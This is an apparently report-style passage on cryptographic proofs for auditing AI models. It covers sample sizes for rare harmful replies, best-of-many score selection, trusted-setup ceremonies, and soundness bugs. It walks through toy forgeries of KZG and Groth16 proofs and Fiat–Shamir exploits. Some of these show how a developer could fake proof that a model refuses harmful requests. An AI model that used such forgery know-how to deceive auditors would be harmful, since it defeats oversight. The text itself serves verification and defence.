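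Repeated attempts make a bad model more likely to pass, even when the auditor draws new examples each time. If each attempt has a 0.00067 chance of wrongly succeeding, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00067)²⁰, or about 1.3%. The chance rises much faster with smaller audits. On 1,000 examples, a model that is wrong 9% of the time has about a 1.3% chance of passing by making 70 or fewer mistakes in a single attempt, and about a 24% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

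An auditor who knows how many attempts the developer made can correct for them fairly easily. Raising the sample from 10,000 to about 13,700 examples keeps the total risk over 20 attempts below 0.0007. But the auditor also has to know about attempts the developer made with other auditors.

### Rare harms

An error rate of a few percent may be acceptable for a model that sorts insurance claims, but not for one that might explain how to make a weapon. As with spot checks, if a model gives a harmful reply to a share p of requests, an auditor needs about 3/p random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After n random requests without a harmful reply, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 3/n.

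Ten thousand clean replies show only that the rate of harmful replies is below about one in 3,300. To show that it is below one in a million, the auditor needs about three million clean replies. If one of n replies is harmful, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs about 4.7 million replies. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion requests would produce about a thousand harmful replies.

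At the 110 tokens a second that Razzaq reports for FlashProve, proving three million requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 323 days, or 100 of them a little over three days. Based on the overhead that Pogorelec reports, running the same requests without proofs would take one H100 three to five days. The proofs would fill about 56 terabytes, and checking them would take about two years on a single processor thread. A large developer could manage this for an important release, but would have to repeat it for each new version.

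Finding three million fresh and realistic requests would probably be harder than proving the replies. At this scale, the auditor would also need another model to judge whether each reply is harmful. If that model misses half of the harmful replies, the auditor needs twice as many requests to reach the same conclusion.

Forecasting can replace some of this testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, instead of waiting for it to happen. The paper found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this pattern to forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. A developer could in principle prove the measured probabilities for a committed model, but the forecast also relies on the pattern continuing,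 which nobody has proved.

Both methods assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, but people who want harmful answers don't choose their requests at random. Someone who finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards will use it repeatedly and may share it, so a request that was one in a billion during the audit could become common within a day.

### The best of many proved scores

A developer can prove the scores of many models and publish only the best. Suppose it trains 20 models that are each right 90% of the time, and an auditor tests each on a separate set of 1,000 new examples. The scores will typically differ from 90% by about one percentage point, and the highest of the 20 will average about 91.8%. The developer can publish a valid proof of that score, although the model is no better than the other 19. With 10,000 examples per model, the highest score would average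 about 90.6%.

Developers normally choose between versions of a model, but this biases the published scores when they choose by those same scores. A developer can avoid this bias by comparing the versions on its own data and committing to one before the auditor draws any examples.

Developers of leading models have been able to choose in this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models using people's votes between pairs of anonymous replies. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

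To measure the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the difference. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose this in the paper.

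Commitments would have solved only part of the problem. Singh and colleagues report that the site didn't guarantee that the ranked version was the one the company offered to customers. A proof could confirm that the two were the same, but a proof about the published version would not have revealed the other 26 versions.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar bias in experiments that tuned a model's set-up on a benchmark and reported the best set-up's score. The reported scores were too high on average in all four groups of experiments, which covered 11 open models.

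Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, since near-copies give a developer fewer chances of a high score by luck. In their illustrations, 27 related versions inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. They also examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tried only one version, so hidden selection is not the main problem for most neighbouring places on that leaderboard.

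Some evidence also suggests that selective reporting doesn't distort benchmarks much overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading labs report publicly with their abilities on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant difference. However, the first group included any benchmark on which a leading lab had reported a result even once, so the comparison could easily miss a single company that chose its best model version for one announcement.

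Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of versions that a company can test privately at once, for example to three. Auditors could apply the same idea to proved scores by entering each commitment in a public register before drawing the examples, publishing every result, and counting a missing proof as a failure. Customers could then see that a score of 91.8% was the best of 20. This works only if the auditors share one register and keep the examples secret until the developer has committed. If the test is public, a developer can run it privately on any number of versions and register only the best one.

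## What must be trusted in a trusted setup?

Some proof systems are sound only if nobody knows a particular secret number. Their creators use the number once, to compute public parameters for all provers and verifiers, and must then destroy it. This procedure is called a trusted setup. Anyone who keeps the number can convince any verifier of false statements, for example that a model scored 100% when it got every question wrong.

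### A hidden point

A polynomial can contain millions of numbers, but its value at any one point is a single number. The KZG commitment, named after the cryptographers Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, uses the value at one point as a short commitment to the whole polynomial. The prover must not know this point, because a prover who knew it could easily find other polynomials with the same value there. The setup therefore picks a random point, τ (tau), and hides it from everyone.

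The prover still has to compute values at τ. The setup makes this possible by publishing the powers of τ as the points G, τ·G, τ²·G and so on, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points or multiply them by ordinary numbers, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover τ from τ·G. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of published powers limits how complex a statement can be.

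Suppose τ is 10 and the developer of the toy model f(x) = 3x + 5 wants to commit to it. The developer adds 3 times τ·G to 5 times G and publishes the result. That result is 35·G, since f(10) = 35, although the developer knows neither the 10 nor the 35. (A real commitment would also include random numbers to hide the weights.) To prove that the model gives 11 on input 2, the developer "opens" the commitment at 2:

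1. If f(2) = 11, then f(x) − 11 is zero at x = 2, so x − 2 divides it exactly. Here 3x − 6 = 3 × (x − 2), and the quotient is 3.
2. The developer sends the quotient's value at τ in disguise, which is 3·G.
3. The verifier checks that the quotient times τ − 2 equals the committed value minus 11. In this case 3 × 8 = 35 − 11. The verifier sees only disguised numbers, but a function called a pairing can check one multiplication between them.

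Now suppose the developer claims that the output is 50. Dividing f(x) − 50 by x − 2 leaves a remainder of −39, because 3x − 45 = 3 × (x − 2) − 39. To pass the check anyway, the developer would have to send 3 − 39/(τ − 2) in disguise, which requires dividing by τ − 2. Cryptographers assume, but can't prove, that this is infeasible using only the published powers. This is called the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption.

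Someone who knows that τ is 10 can forge a proof by solving the verifier's equation. To claim that the committed model gives 50 on input 2, they need a number q for which q × 8 = 35 − 50 modulo 101. The right-hand side is −15, which equals 86 modulo 101, and q = 36 works because 36 × 8 = 288, which also equals 86 modulo 101. The forger sends 36·G, and the verifier accepts the claim. The same calculation works for any output on any input except 10.

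The forged proof is also a genuine proof about another model, g(x) = 36x + 79. That model gives 50 on input 2, and g(10) is 35, so it has the same commitment as f. Knowing τ therefore also breaks the binding property of the commitment, because a developer can publish one commitment and choose later which weights to claim it was made from.

In the toy example, a cheater could find τ by trying every possible value. Real systems choose τ from more than 10⁷⁵ values, too many to try. They use several commitments and openings to prove a whole computation, but someone who knows τ can make every opening pass.

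### How a ceremony works

If one person generates the parameters, that person knows τ, at least for a moment. Projects therefore usually divide the work among several people in a ceremony. The parameters start with τ = 1. Each participant in turn picks a secret random number r and multiplies the first power of τ by r, the second by r², and so on. The final τ is the product of everyone's secrets.

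If two participants pick 7 and 88, they produce the toy setup's τ of 10, because 7 × 88 = 616, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 101. If the first participant keeps the 7, they know only that τ is 7 times an unknown number from 1 to 100, modulo 101. As that number varies, τ takes every value from 1 to 100 exactly once, so the 7 alone reveals nothing about τ. The same is true if 999 of 1,000 participants pool their secrets. A ceremony is secure if at least one participant chooses an unpredictable number and destroys it.

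Other people can check most of what a participant does. Ng and colleagues list three checks from an earlier design for public ceremonies:

- The participant must prove that they know r and applied it to the previous parameters. Otherwise, the last person could throw away everyone else's work and publish the powers of a number of their own.
- The new list must consist of the powers of one number.
- r must not be zero, because that would wipe out all earlier contributions.

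No check can show that a participant destroyed r, because the published parameters are the same whether the participant deleted it or kept a copy. Outsiders therefore have to trust that at least one participant deleted it.

In 2016, six people took part in a setup ceremony for Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. *The Design of the Ceremony*, an account by Zcash's developer, Electric Coin Company, describes how the six worked in different places, bought new computers, removed the radios and passed messages on write-once discs. It concedes that they could have staged everything, including the video recordings, and kept the secret. One participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, had been sceptical from the start and later gave a talk about the ceremony titled *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*.

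Later ceremonies were much larger. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* reports 87 contributions to the first phase of Zcash's next setup and more than 90 to the second. The Ethereum blockchain's 2023 KZG ceremony received 141,416 contributions over 208 days, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2024). The number of people who contributed is unknown and probably much smaller, because many contributions came from linked accounts controlled by one person or group. These accounts did not weaken the result, because dishonest contributions can't undo an honest one.

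Each additional contributor makes it more likely that at least one is honest, as the security firm NCC Group points out in *Security considerations of zk-SNARK parameter multi-party computation*. If each participant independently had a 50% chance of failing to destroy their secret or letting it leak, all six participants in a small ceremony would fail about 1.6% of the time. With 87 participants, the chance would be less than one in 10²⁶.

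These figures depend on the participants failing independently. If they all run the same program and there is a 1% chance that it picks predictable numbers, the risk stays at least 1% however many people join. Pruden and Matlala (2021) recommend choosing participants who are unrelated to one another, to make collusion less likely. Using different software and equipment makes a shared failure less likely. In Zcash's second setup, one participant wrote his own version of the software, and two others took radioactive material up in a plane to generate their random numbers.

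### Which proof systems need a setup?

The Groth16 proof system needs a separate setup for each circuit. The first phase of its setup ceremony produces powers of τ that any project can reuse, and the second adds new secrets for one circuit. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) calls this per-circuit setup impractical for typical large-scale uses, although Groth16 compensates with smaller proofs and less work for the prover.

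*PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) needs only a universal setup, whose parameters work for every circuit up to a certain size. The parameters are also updatable, so someone who distrusts the original ceremony can add their own secret later. The update protects only proofs and commitments made with the new parameters.

Transparent systems need no secret numbers, so anyone can compute the public parameters from scratch. Most of them build their commitments from hashes, as in the STARK proofs that OtterSec (2026) describes. Their proofs are usually larger and take longer to check. A Groth16 proof is 128 bytes and a basic PLONK proof about 500 bytes, while a FlashProve-Next proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights is about 8 MB, though other design choices also affect these sizes.

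Systems for proving AI models use all three approaches. FlashProve-Next, which Song designed, builds its commitments from hashes. Its "setup proof" is an ordinary proof that the provider formed its commitment correctly, and it leaves no secret that would let anyone forge proofs.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of a 671-billion-weight model, and states that it needs no trusted setup. The paper also mentions a "universal and updatable" reference string, which usually means parameters generated from a secret. The claim that no trusted setup is needed still appears to be right, because the underlying proof system, Kimchi, uses commitments that don't depend on a hidden τ and elliptic curves that lack the pairings a KZG check needs.

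*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses a version of KZG. Its system divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proves five of them. *Bionetta* (2025), a system for proving models on users' own devices, uses a variant of Groth16 but can switch to other proof systems.

| | Circuit-specific | Universal | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Groth16 | PLONK with KZG | STARKs |
| Secret numbers | new ones for each circuit | one set for all circuits up to a size limit | none |
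| A new architecture needs | another second-phase ceremony | no ceremony, unless the circuit is too large | no ceremony |
| Used for AI models by | *Bionetta* | Lim and Yong | Song, Wang |

Very short proofs are valuable on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte and every step of checking. A regulator auditing a model can easily download an 8 MB proof. A transparent system is generally the better choice for such audits, because it removes a source of undetectable fraud and adds little work for the verifier.

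Transparent systems that use only hashes also avoid a quantum risk that remains even after a perfect ceremony. The ceremony's public parameters include τ·G, and a large enough quantum computer could recover τ from it. Whoever ran that computer could then forge proofs and open old commitments to different values.

### Published parameters that allowed forgery

Keeping τ secret isn't enough if the setup publishes something it shouldn't. In March 2018, the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found such a mistake in the proof system Zcash was using. The parameters included extra elements that honest provers never needed. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) showed that anyone could use these elements to turn a valid proof of one statement into a proof of any other. If a proof system for inference had this flaw, anyone with a valid proof of one honest reply could forge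 proofs of arbitrary replies.

The forgery would have worked even if all six participants had kept their secrets safe, because the error was in the published description of the proof system, and the ceremony's public transcript contained the extra elements that made the forgery possible. Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) recounts how the Zcash company took the transcript offline and pretended to have deleted it by accident. The company replaced the proof system in October 2018 and disclosed the flaw the following February. A public transcript normally makes a ceremony more trustworthy because outsiders can check it, but distributing this one more widely would have increased the risk of counterfeiting.

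Zcash's developers saw no sign that anyone had counterfeited coins, but they couldn't be certain (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*). The flaw also affected other currencies built on the same proof system. The Zcash team warned the teams behind two of them in advance, but some smaller currencies still appeared vulnerable when the news came out.

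### A setup without its last step

In early 2026, attackers exploited a much simpler failure in two small cryptocurrency projects, Veil Cash and FoomCash. Both used Groth16 with snarkjs, a popular toolkit, and had skipped the second phase of the setup.

A Groth16 proof consists of three disguised numbers, A, B and C. Without the disguise, the verifier's check is

A × B = α × β + x × γ + C × δ.

Here α, β, γ and δ come from the setup, and the verifier computes x from the public statement. The second phase is supposed to multiply δ by secret random numbers. Until someone does this, snarkjs uses the same placeholder for γ and δ. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains what a cheater can then do:

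1. Choose C = −x. Since γ and δ are equal, the last two terms cancel.
2. Copy A = α and B = β from the public verification key. The two sides are now equal.

For example, let α = 4, β = 7 and γ = δ = 1, and suppose a false statement gives x = 50. Modulo 101, −50 is 51, so the cheater sends 4, 7 and 51. The left-hand side is 28, and the right-hand side is 28 + 50 + 51 = 129, which is also 28 modulo 101. This method works for every possible statement and requires no witness or secret. If the second phase had taken place, the cheater would have needed C = −x × γ/δ, and nobody can work out that ratio without the setup's secrets.

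Veil Cash let users deposit coins and later withdraw them by proving they had made a deposit. On 20 or 21 February, an attacker made 29 withdrawals without a deposit and took all 2.9 ether in the pool, worth about $5,700 by DefiLlama's figures. FoomCash lost far more a few days later. zkSecurity puts the loss at about $1.4 million to $1.5 million and says well-meaning hackers took the money to keep it from thieves. Rekt News' *Default Settings* (2026) puts the loss at $2.26 million.

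Anyone who looked at the verification keys could have seen that γ and δ were equal. zkSecurity, which audits proof systems, admits that it could have missed the error because clients often exclude deployment from its reviews. An auditor of an AI model should therefore check the deployed parameters as well as the circuit's code. This would catch a skipped setup step, but it can't reveal whether someone kept a copy of τ.

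### Who should run the setup for an audit?

If the developer runs the setup alone, its proofs don't protect an auditor against the developer. The auditor would have to trust the developer to have destroyed τ, and an auditor who trusts the developer that much could believe the reported score without a proof. The proofs would still protect customers against a routing service or a hacker, as long as neither obtains τ.

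Researchers often generate the parameters for a prototype themselves. Lim and Yong did so locally with a test routine, and they warn that such parameters are adequate for measuring performance but not secure against whoever generated them. Their timings are useful evidence about speed, but anyone who wanted to rely on the proofs would first need parameters from a proper ceremony.

If the auditor runs the setup alone, the developer can't forge proofs, but it might worry that the auditor could choose malicious parameters that expose the model's weights. Fuchsbauer shows that, under a plausible assumption, the most efficient zkSNARKs keep their witnesses, which here include the weights, secret even with malicious parameters, or need only small changes to do so.

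Proofs made with the auditor's parameters are much less useful to anyone else. The auditor could sell τ to the developer without the public ever knowing. It could also frame the developer by forging a proof that the committed model had explained how to make a weapon, and a court would have no way to tell whether the model had really done so.

The developer and the auditor can solve most of this by holding a ceremony together. Each one's secret protects it if the other cheats. Customers still have to consider whether the two colluded, particularly if the developer pays the auditor. Adding competitors, universities and consumer groups to the ceremony would make collusion much less plausible.

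The same reasoning makes ceremonies attractive for rival states that want to verify each other's AI systems. If two states each contribute a secret, neither has to trust the other, because each knows that it destroyed its own. Each would want to write its own software, buy its own computers and confirm that the final parameters include its contribution. A third country that took no part would have to trust that at least one of the two was honest and that they hadn't colluded.

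Espionage is the main remaining danger. If one state steals the other's secret during the ceremony, it knows both numbers and can forge proofs for as long as the parameters remain in use. The victim would still believe that its own contribution protected it. A transparent system has no such secret to steal, so two states with good intelligence services have a strong reason to choose one.

### New architectures

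A developer that retrains a model without changing its architecture can keep the old setup, because the weights are part of the witness and changing them doesn't change the circuit. Adding or widening a layer does change the circuit, and Groth16 then needs another second-phase ceremony. Electric Coin Company's *Announcing the Sapling MPC* notes that any change to Zcash's construction likewise required new parameters.

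Repeating the ceremony for each new circuit would burden companies that redesign their models several times a year. To check that the parameters belong to the right circuit, participants must also see the circuit, which reveals the model's architecture. Each ceremony also adds to the risk of failure. If each had an independent 1% chance of being completely compromised, the chance that at least one of ten was compromised would be nearly 10%.

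*Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (Hassan and Rouhani, 2026) proposes automating trusted setup. A network of computers would regenerate the parameters at regular intervals, with a different random subset taking part each time. A leaked secret would then affect only the proofs and commitments made with that interval's parameters. But every subset must contain at least one honest participant, and a small group of automated machines running the same software may fail together.

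With a universal setup, a new architecture needs no new secrets as long as the circuit is small enough. This limit can be a problem for AI. Ng and colleagues report that the Ethereum upgrade for which the KZG ceremony was held needs lists of between 4,096 and 32,768 powers. Song's proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights covers about 1.5 billion values, roughly 46,000 times the length of the longest of these lists. A developer would have to divide the computation into very small pieces to reuse Ethereum's parameters, or use a much longer list from another ceremony.

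### Forgeries that look like honest proofs

A verifier can't detect a corrupted setup by studying the proofs. This follows from how cryptographers define zero knowledge. To show that a proof reveals nothing about the witness, they describe a simulator, a procedure that makes equally convincing proofs without the witness. With a trusted setup, the simulator can do this because it knows the setup's secret. Sefranek constructs a simulator for PLONK in *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* and proves that its output is statistically almost identical to honest proofs. Someone who has kept τ can run the same procedure on a false statement.

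In hash-based systems, the simulator instead chooses the hash function's outputs. Nobody can do that in reality, so a forger cannot use the simulator to fake a proof.

Forgery in a cryptocurrency can show up in the accounts. Veil Cash's pool, for example, was empty after the attack. After Zcash's developers fixed another counterfeiting flaw in 2026, they planned an upgrade that would let anyone check the total supply of coins, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026). A forged proof about an AI model takes nothing from anyone's account, so a false score of 91% looks the same as a true one.

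An inspector could look for forgeries by visiting the developer, rerunning some of the proved requests on the stored weights and comparing the outputs. A developer who knows τ could prepare for the visit by finding other weights that fit the same KZG commitment, just as 36 and 79 fit the commitment to 3 and 5. With a real commitment, the developer could even choose the weights freely and adjust the random numbers that hide them to fit the commitment. The developer should therefore also publish an ordinary hash of the weights and a secret random string before making any proofs. The hash doesn't depend on τ, so the inspector could use it to confirm that the stored weights are the original ones.

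## What else could let a false proof pass?

A proof system without a trusted setup can still accept false statements if someone solves the mathematical problem it relies on, or if its designers or programmers made a mistake. Solberg's one-in-nine-trillion limit on a cheater's chance of success depends on the hash function behaving ideally and the code matching the design. Even a 1% chance that an attacker can exploit a flaw in the verifier program would be a far greater risk.

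### Learning the question before answering

The Fiat–Shamir transform uses a hash to pick the verifier's random tests, called challenges. It is secure only if the hash covers every value that the prover could otherwise adjust after learning the challenges.

Suppose a customer asks the toy model f(x) = 3x + 5 for its outputs on 2 and 3, which are 11 and 14. To save work, the verifier checks both answers at once. It multiplies the second answer by a challenge r, adds the first, and compares the result with 11 + 14r modulo 101, the total that the committed weights give. The developer wants to claim that the output on 2 is 20.

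- If the hash covers both answers, the developer has to choose them before learning r. Whatever false pair it picks, the totals agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of r. Real systems use far more than 101 values.
- If the hash leaves out the answers, the developer can learn r first. Say r is 10, so the correct total is 151, or 50 modulo 101. The developer claims 20 and 3, because 20 + 10 × 3 is also 50, and the verifier accepts.

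The security firm OtterSec reported this kind of mistake in six systems in *Unfaithful Claims* (2026). Most are zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, so developers don't have to design a circuit for each computation. In Cairo-M, Expander and Binius64, the hash left out public data such as inputs and outputs. In Jolt, Nexus and Ceno, it left out intermediate results that the prover supplies and the verifier uses in its equations. An attacker could use the flaw to get proofs of impossible claims accepted, such as a claim to know a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

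| System | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |

Each repair took one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and don't list what a program should hash. In a system with many parts, each programmer may assume that another part hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are tempted to leave values out. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake because they run an honest prover.

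Expander is the most relevant of the six to AI. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that uses Expander to prove the outputs of image networks, and notes that another toolkit, zkPyTorch, uses it too. The paper appeared in October 2025, about three months before Expander's repair. OtterSec does not report forging a proof about a neural network. But the statement in a proof of inference consists largely of public inputs and outputs, so anyone who relies on either toolkit should confirm that its verifier includes the repair.

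The toolkit that South and colleagues used, ezkl, builds on a different system, Halo2, which automatically hashes each value the prover sends. This makes the mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Binius64 has a similar design, and its programmers still forgot to hash the public data.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the Fiat–Shamir transform can fail even when programmers hash everything they should. They attacked a class of protocols based on GKR, a method of checking a circuit layer by layer, and their attack works whichever hash function the system uses (recounted in Fenzi, 2026, *How to prove more false statements*).

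Security proofs for the transform usually treat the hash function as a source of random answers that no circuit can compute. But a real hash function is a short program, so a circuit can compute it. The attacker designs a circuit that computes the challenge the verifier will use and exploits this to get a false output accepted. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can design a new circuit for it.

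The attacker therefore needs some control over the circuit. The attacker has little control if the verifier builds the circuit from a public description of a standard language model. The risk is greater if the developer supplies its own program or keeps the architecture secret.

Fenzi, who also worked on FlashProve, extends the attack to systems that automatically turn a program into a circuit, including variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. Fenzi also proves that these systems can prevent the attack simply by computing the first challenge from the finished circuit instead of from the program that generated it.

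In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds the 2025 result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the situations are still "highly contrived". Fenzi calls the same protocols natural and notes that people have deployed them. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the protocols are in use but a circuit that computes its own challenge is very unusual. Schneier says the result also rules out a general proof that the transform is secure. JSTprove, zkPyTorch and DeepProve all use GKR-based methods, so their users have to judge whether each circuit is harmless.

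### Checks missing from the circuit

A circuit must force the prover to use the right value at every step. If its designer forgets a check, honest proofs still pass, so the mistake can go unnoticed. A dishonest prover can then use other values, and the proof establishes a weaker statement than advertised.

Rounding in a neural network shows how easily a false proof can pass. After multiplying two rounded numbers, the network divides the product by a scale and drops the remainder. Gold and colleagues have the prover supply the quotient q and remainder r, which the circuit checks. With a scale of 10 and a product of 37, the circuit checks that 10q + r = 37 modulo 101, and the correct values are q = 3 and r = 7.

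- If the circuit sets no limit on r, the prover can choose any q. For example, q = 50 and r = 42 pass, because 542 leaves remainder 37 when divided by 101.
- If the circuit requires r to be between 0 and 9 but sets no limit on q, then q = 94 and r = 6 pass, because 946 also leaves remainder 37.
- If both must be between 0 and 9, then 10q + r is at most 99 and can't wrap around. Only 3 and 7 pass.

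Many networks also use neurons that leave a positive number c unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The circuit has to check that the neuron's output is at least 0, at least c, and equal to one of the two. If the designer forgot the second check, a prover could set any neuron's output to 0. The proof would then establish only that the committed weights give this reply with some neurons switched off, possibly including those that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

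*zkFuzz* (2025) defines such bugs as mismatches between what a program can do and what its circuit allows. In its evaluation, nearly half of real-world bugs involved inputs that crash the honest program but still satisfy the circuit. For example, a program stops with an error if it tries to divide 0 by 0, but a circuit that checks only q × 0 = 0 accepts every q.

RISC Zero, a general-purpose zkVM, had a serious bug in 2025. According to HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker*, a missing constraint would have let a dishonest prover "prove" that 7 divided by 5 leaves no remainder. The best-documented cases are in general-purpose systems like this one. Fewer people have tried to attack the tools for neural networks, so the lack of similar reports is only weak evidence that those tools are sound.

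Public statements about audits of the ezkl toolkit conflict. Its developer, Zkonduit, states on GitHub that the security firm Trail of Bits audited version 21.0.0, but ezkl's *Security* documentation states that nobody has audited the toolkit and offers no guarantees. Users need to know which version an audit covered, since a later change could remove a necessary check.

A proof can also mislead people when the circuit is right but the program it describes has errors. In spring 2026, Google's Quantum AI group published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a very efficient method for breaking elliptic-curve keys on a quantum computer, in as little as nine minutes. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm exploited memory and logic errors in Google's code to produce a proof that it had an even better method, which it did not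 have. Google has fixed the code, and the errors didn't affect its scientific claims.

An AI evaluation could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer proves that a scoring program gave its model 91%. If the program counts some wrong answers as right because they are strangely formatted, the developer can prove the inflated score without breaking any cryptography.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

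Elliptic-curve proofs, including those based on Groth16 and KZG, are sound only while nobody can feasibly recover a number such as τ from the point τ·G. Hash-based proofs instead need a hash function for which nobody can find collisions. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that FlashProve uses the BLAKE2 hash function and no elliptic curves.

In November 2026, Anthropic published results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption and signature systems designed to resist quantum computers depend on lattice problems being hard. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure. The number of steps it takes grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured part, which is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected.

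The algorithm does not break the systems in use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, writes that the speed-up appears only when n is extremely large, while the standardised systems use 256, 512 or 1,024. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), an expert panel estimated that attacking the smallest versions of two US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, though it expects the attack to improve.

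These results don't weaken hash-based or elliptic-curve proofs, because neither kind relies on lattices. They matter more for proof systems that some cryptographers are building from structured lattices. Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for lattices without that structure.

A separate discovery may matter more for existing proofs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

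Outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve proofs. The companies urge everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, which mainly replace RSA and elliptic-curve systems, so the weaknesses could well affect one of those. But a weakness in the curves that websites use might not extend to the special curves that KZG needs. If it did, anyone who knew the method could recover τ from the published parameters, even if the ceremony had been run perfectly. The people who know the methods include staff at two AI companies whose models a regulator might want to check. The regulator should not rely on elliptic-curve proofs from those companies until it knows whether the weaknesses affect such proofs.

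There is less reason to worry about hash-based proofs. The unaffected US standards include a signature system built entirely from standard hash functions, so the weaknesses probably don't break those functions completely. But hash-based proofs could still be at risk, because unlike that system, they aren't designed to stay secure if someone finds collisions. This evidence also doesn't directly cover BLAKE2, which isn't a US standard hash function.

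Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That is reassuring for bank customers but less so for rival states that want to use proofs to check each other's AI systems, because those states' intelligence services are the likely attackers.

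### Proofs made before and after a break

Suppose someone publishes a method for breaking elliptic-curve proofs in 2028. An honest proof from 2027 would still be good evidence if a public register had recorded its hash at the time, because a forger who learned the method in 2028 could not have made it. An undated proof would be very weak evidence, because anyone could have forged it after the method was published.

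It may be hard to tell when a break became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the weaknesses they found have always existed in the mathematics, and they are not publishing the exact dates they found them. Somebody else may have found the same weaknesses earlier and not disclosed them.

An old commitment can become unreliable even if earlier proofs made with it remain good evidence. After the break, a developer could fit different weights to an elliptic-curve commitment from 2027, just as someone who knows τ can, and use them in new proofs. The same extra hash of the weights prevents this if the developer publishes it before the break.

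A software flaw makes older proofs suspect, because it may have been there since the first release, and anyone who noticed it could have forged proofs until it was repaired. Users of the six systems in OtterSec's study can't find out which old proofs were forged by running them through the repaired verifier. The repair adds values to the hash, which changes the challenges, so honest old proofs should fail too. A developer can make new proofs if it kept the weights, inputs and random strings, but not if it deleted its customers' prompts for privacy.

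### Reducing the risk

A machine-checked proof that the verifier program is correct gives the strongest protection against programming errors. FlashProve's slow verifier has one, and 杨 reports that Lean code makes up 95.2% of the project's repository, almost 400 MB. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), warns that such proofs are highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem, which human experts often have to check. A theorem that treats the hash function as ideal would remain true even if someone used a circuit that computes its own challenge.

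Another safeguard is to have two teams write separate verifiers and accept a proof only if it passes both. This catches mistakes that only one team made. It helps less when the specification is incomplete, since six teams left necessary values out of the hash. zkSecurity compares independent zkVMs on automatically generated tests, which can reveal that one of them executes a program incorrectly. OtterSec found that random testing has little chance of exposing Fiat–Shamir mistakes, so an expert still has to trace every value by hand.

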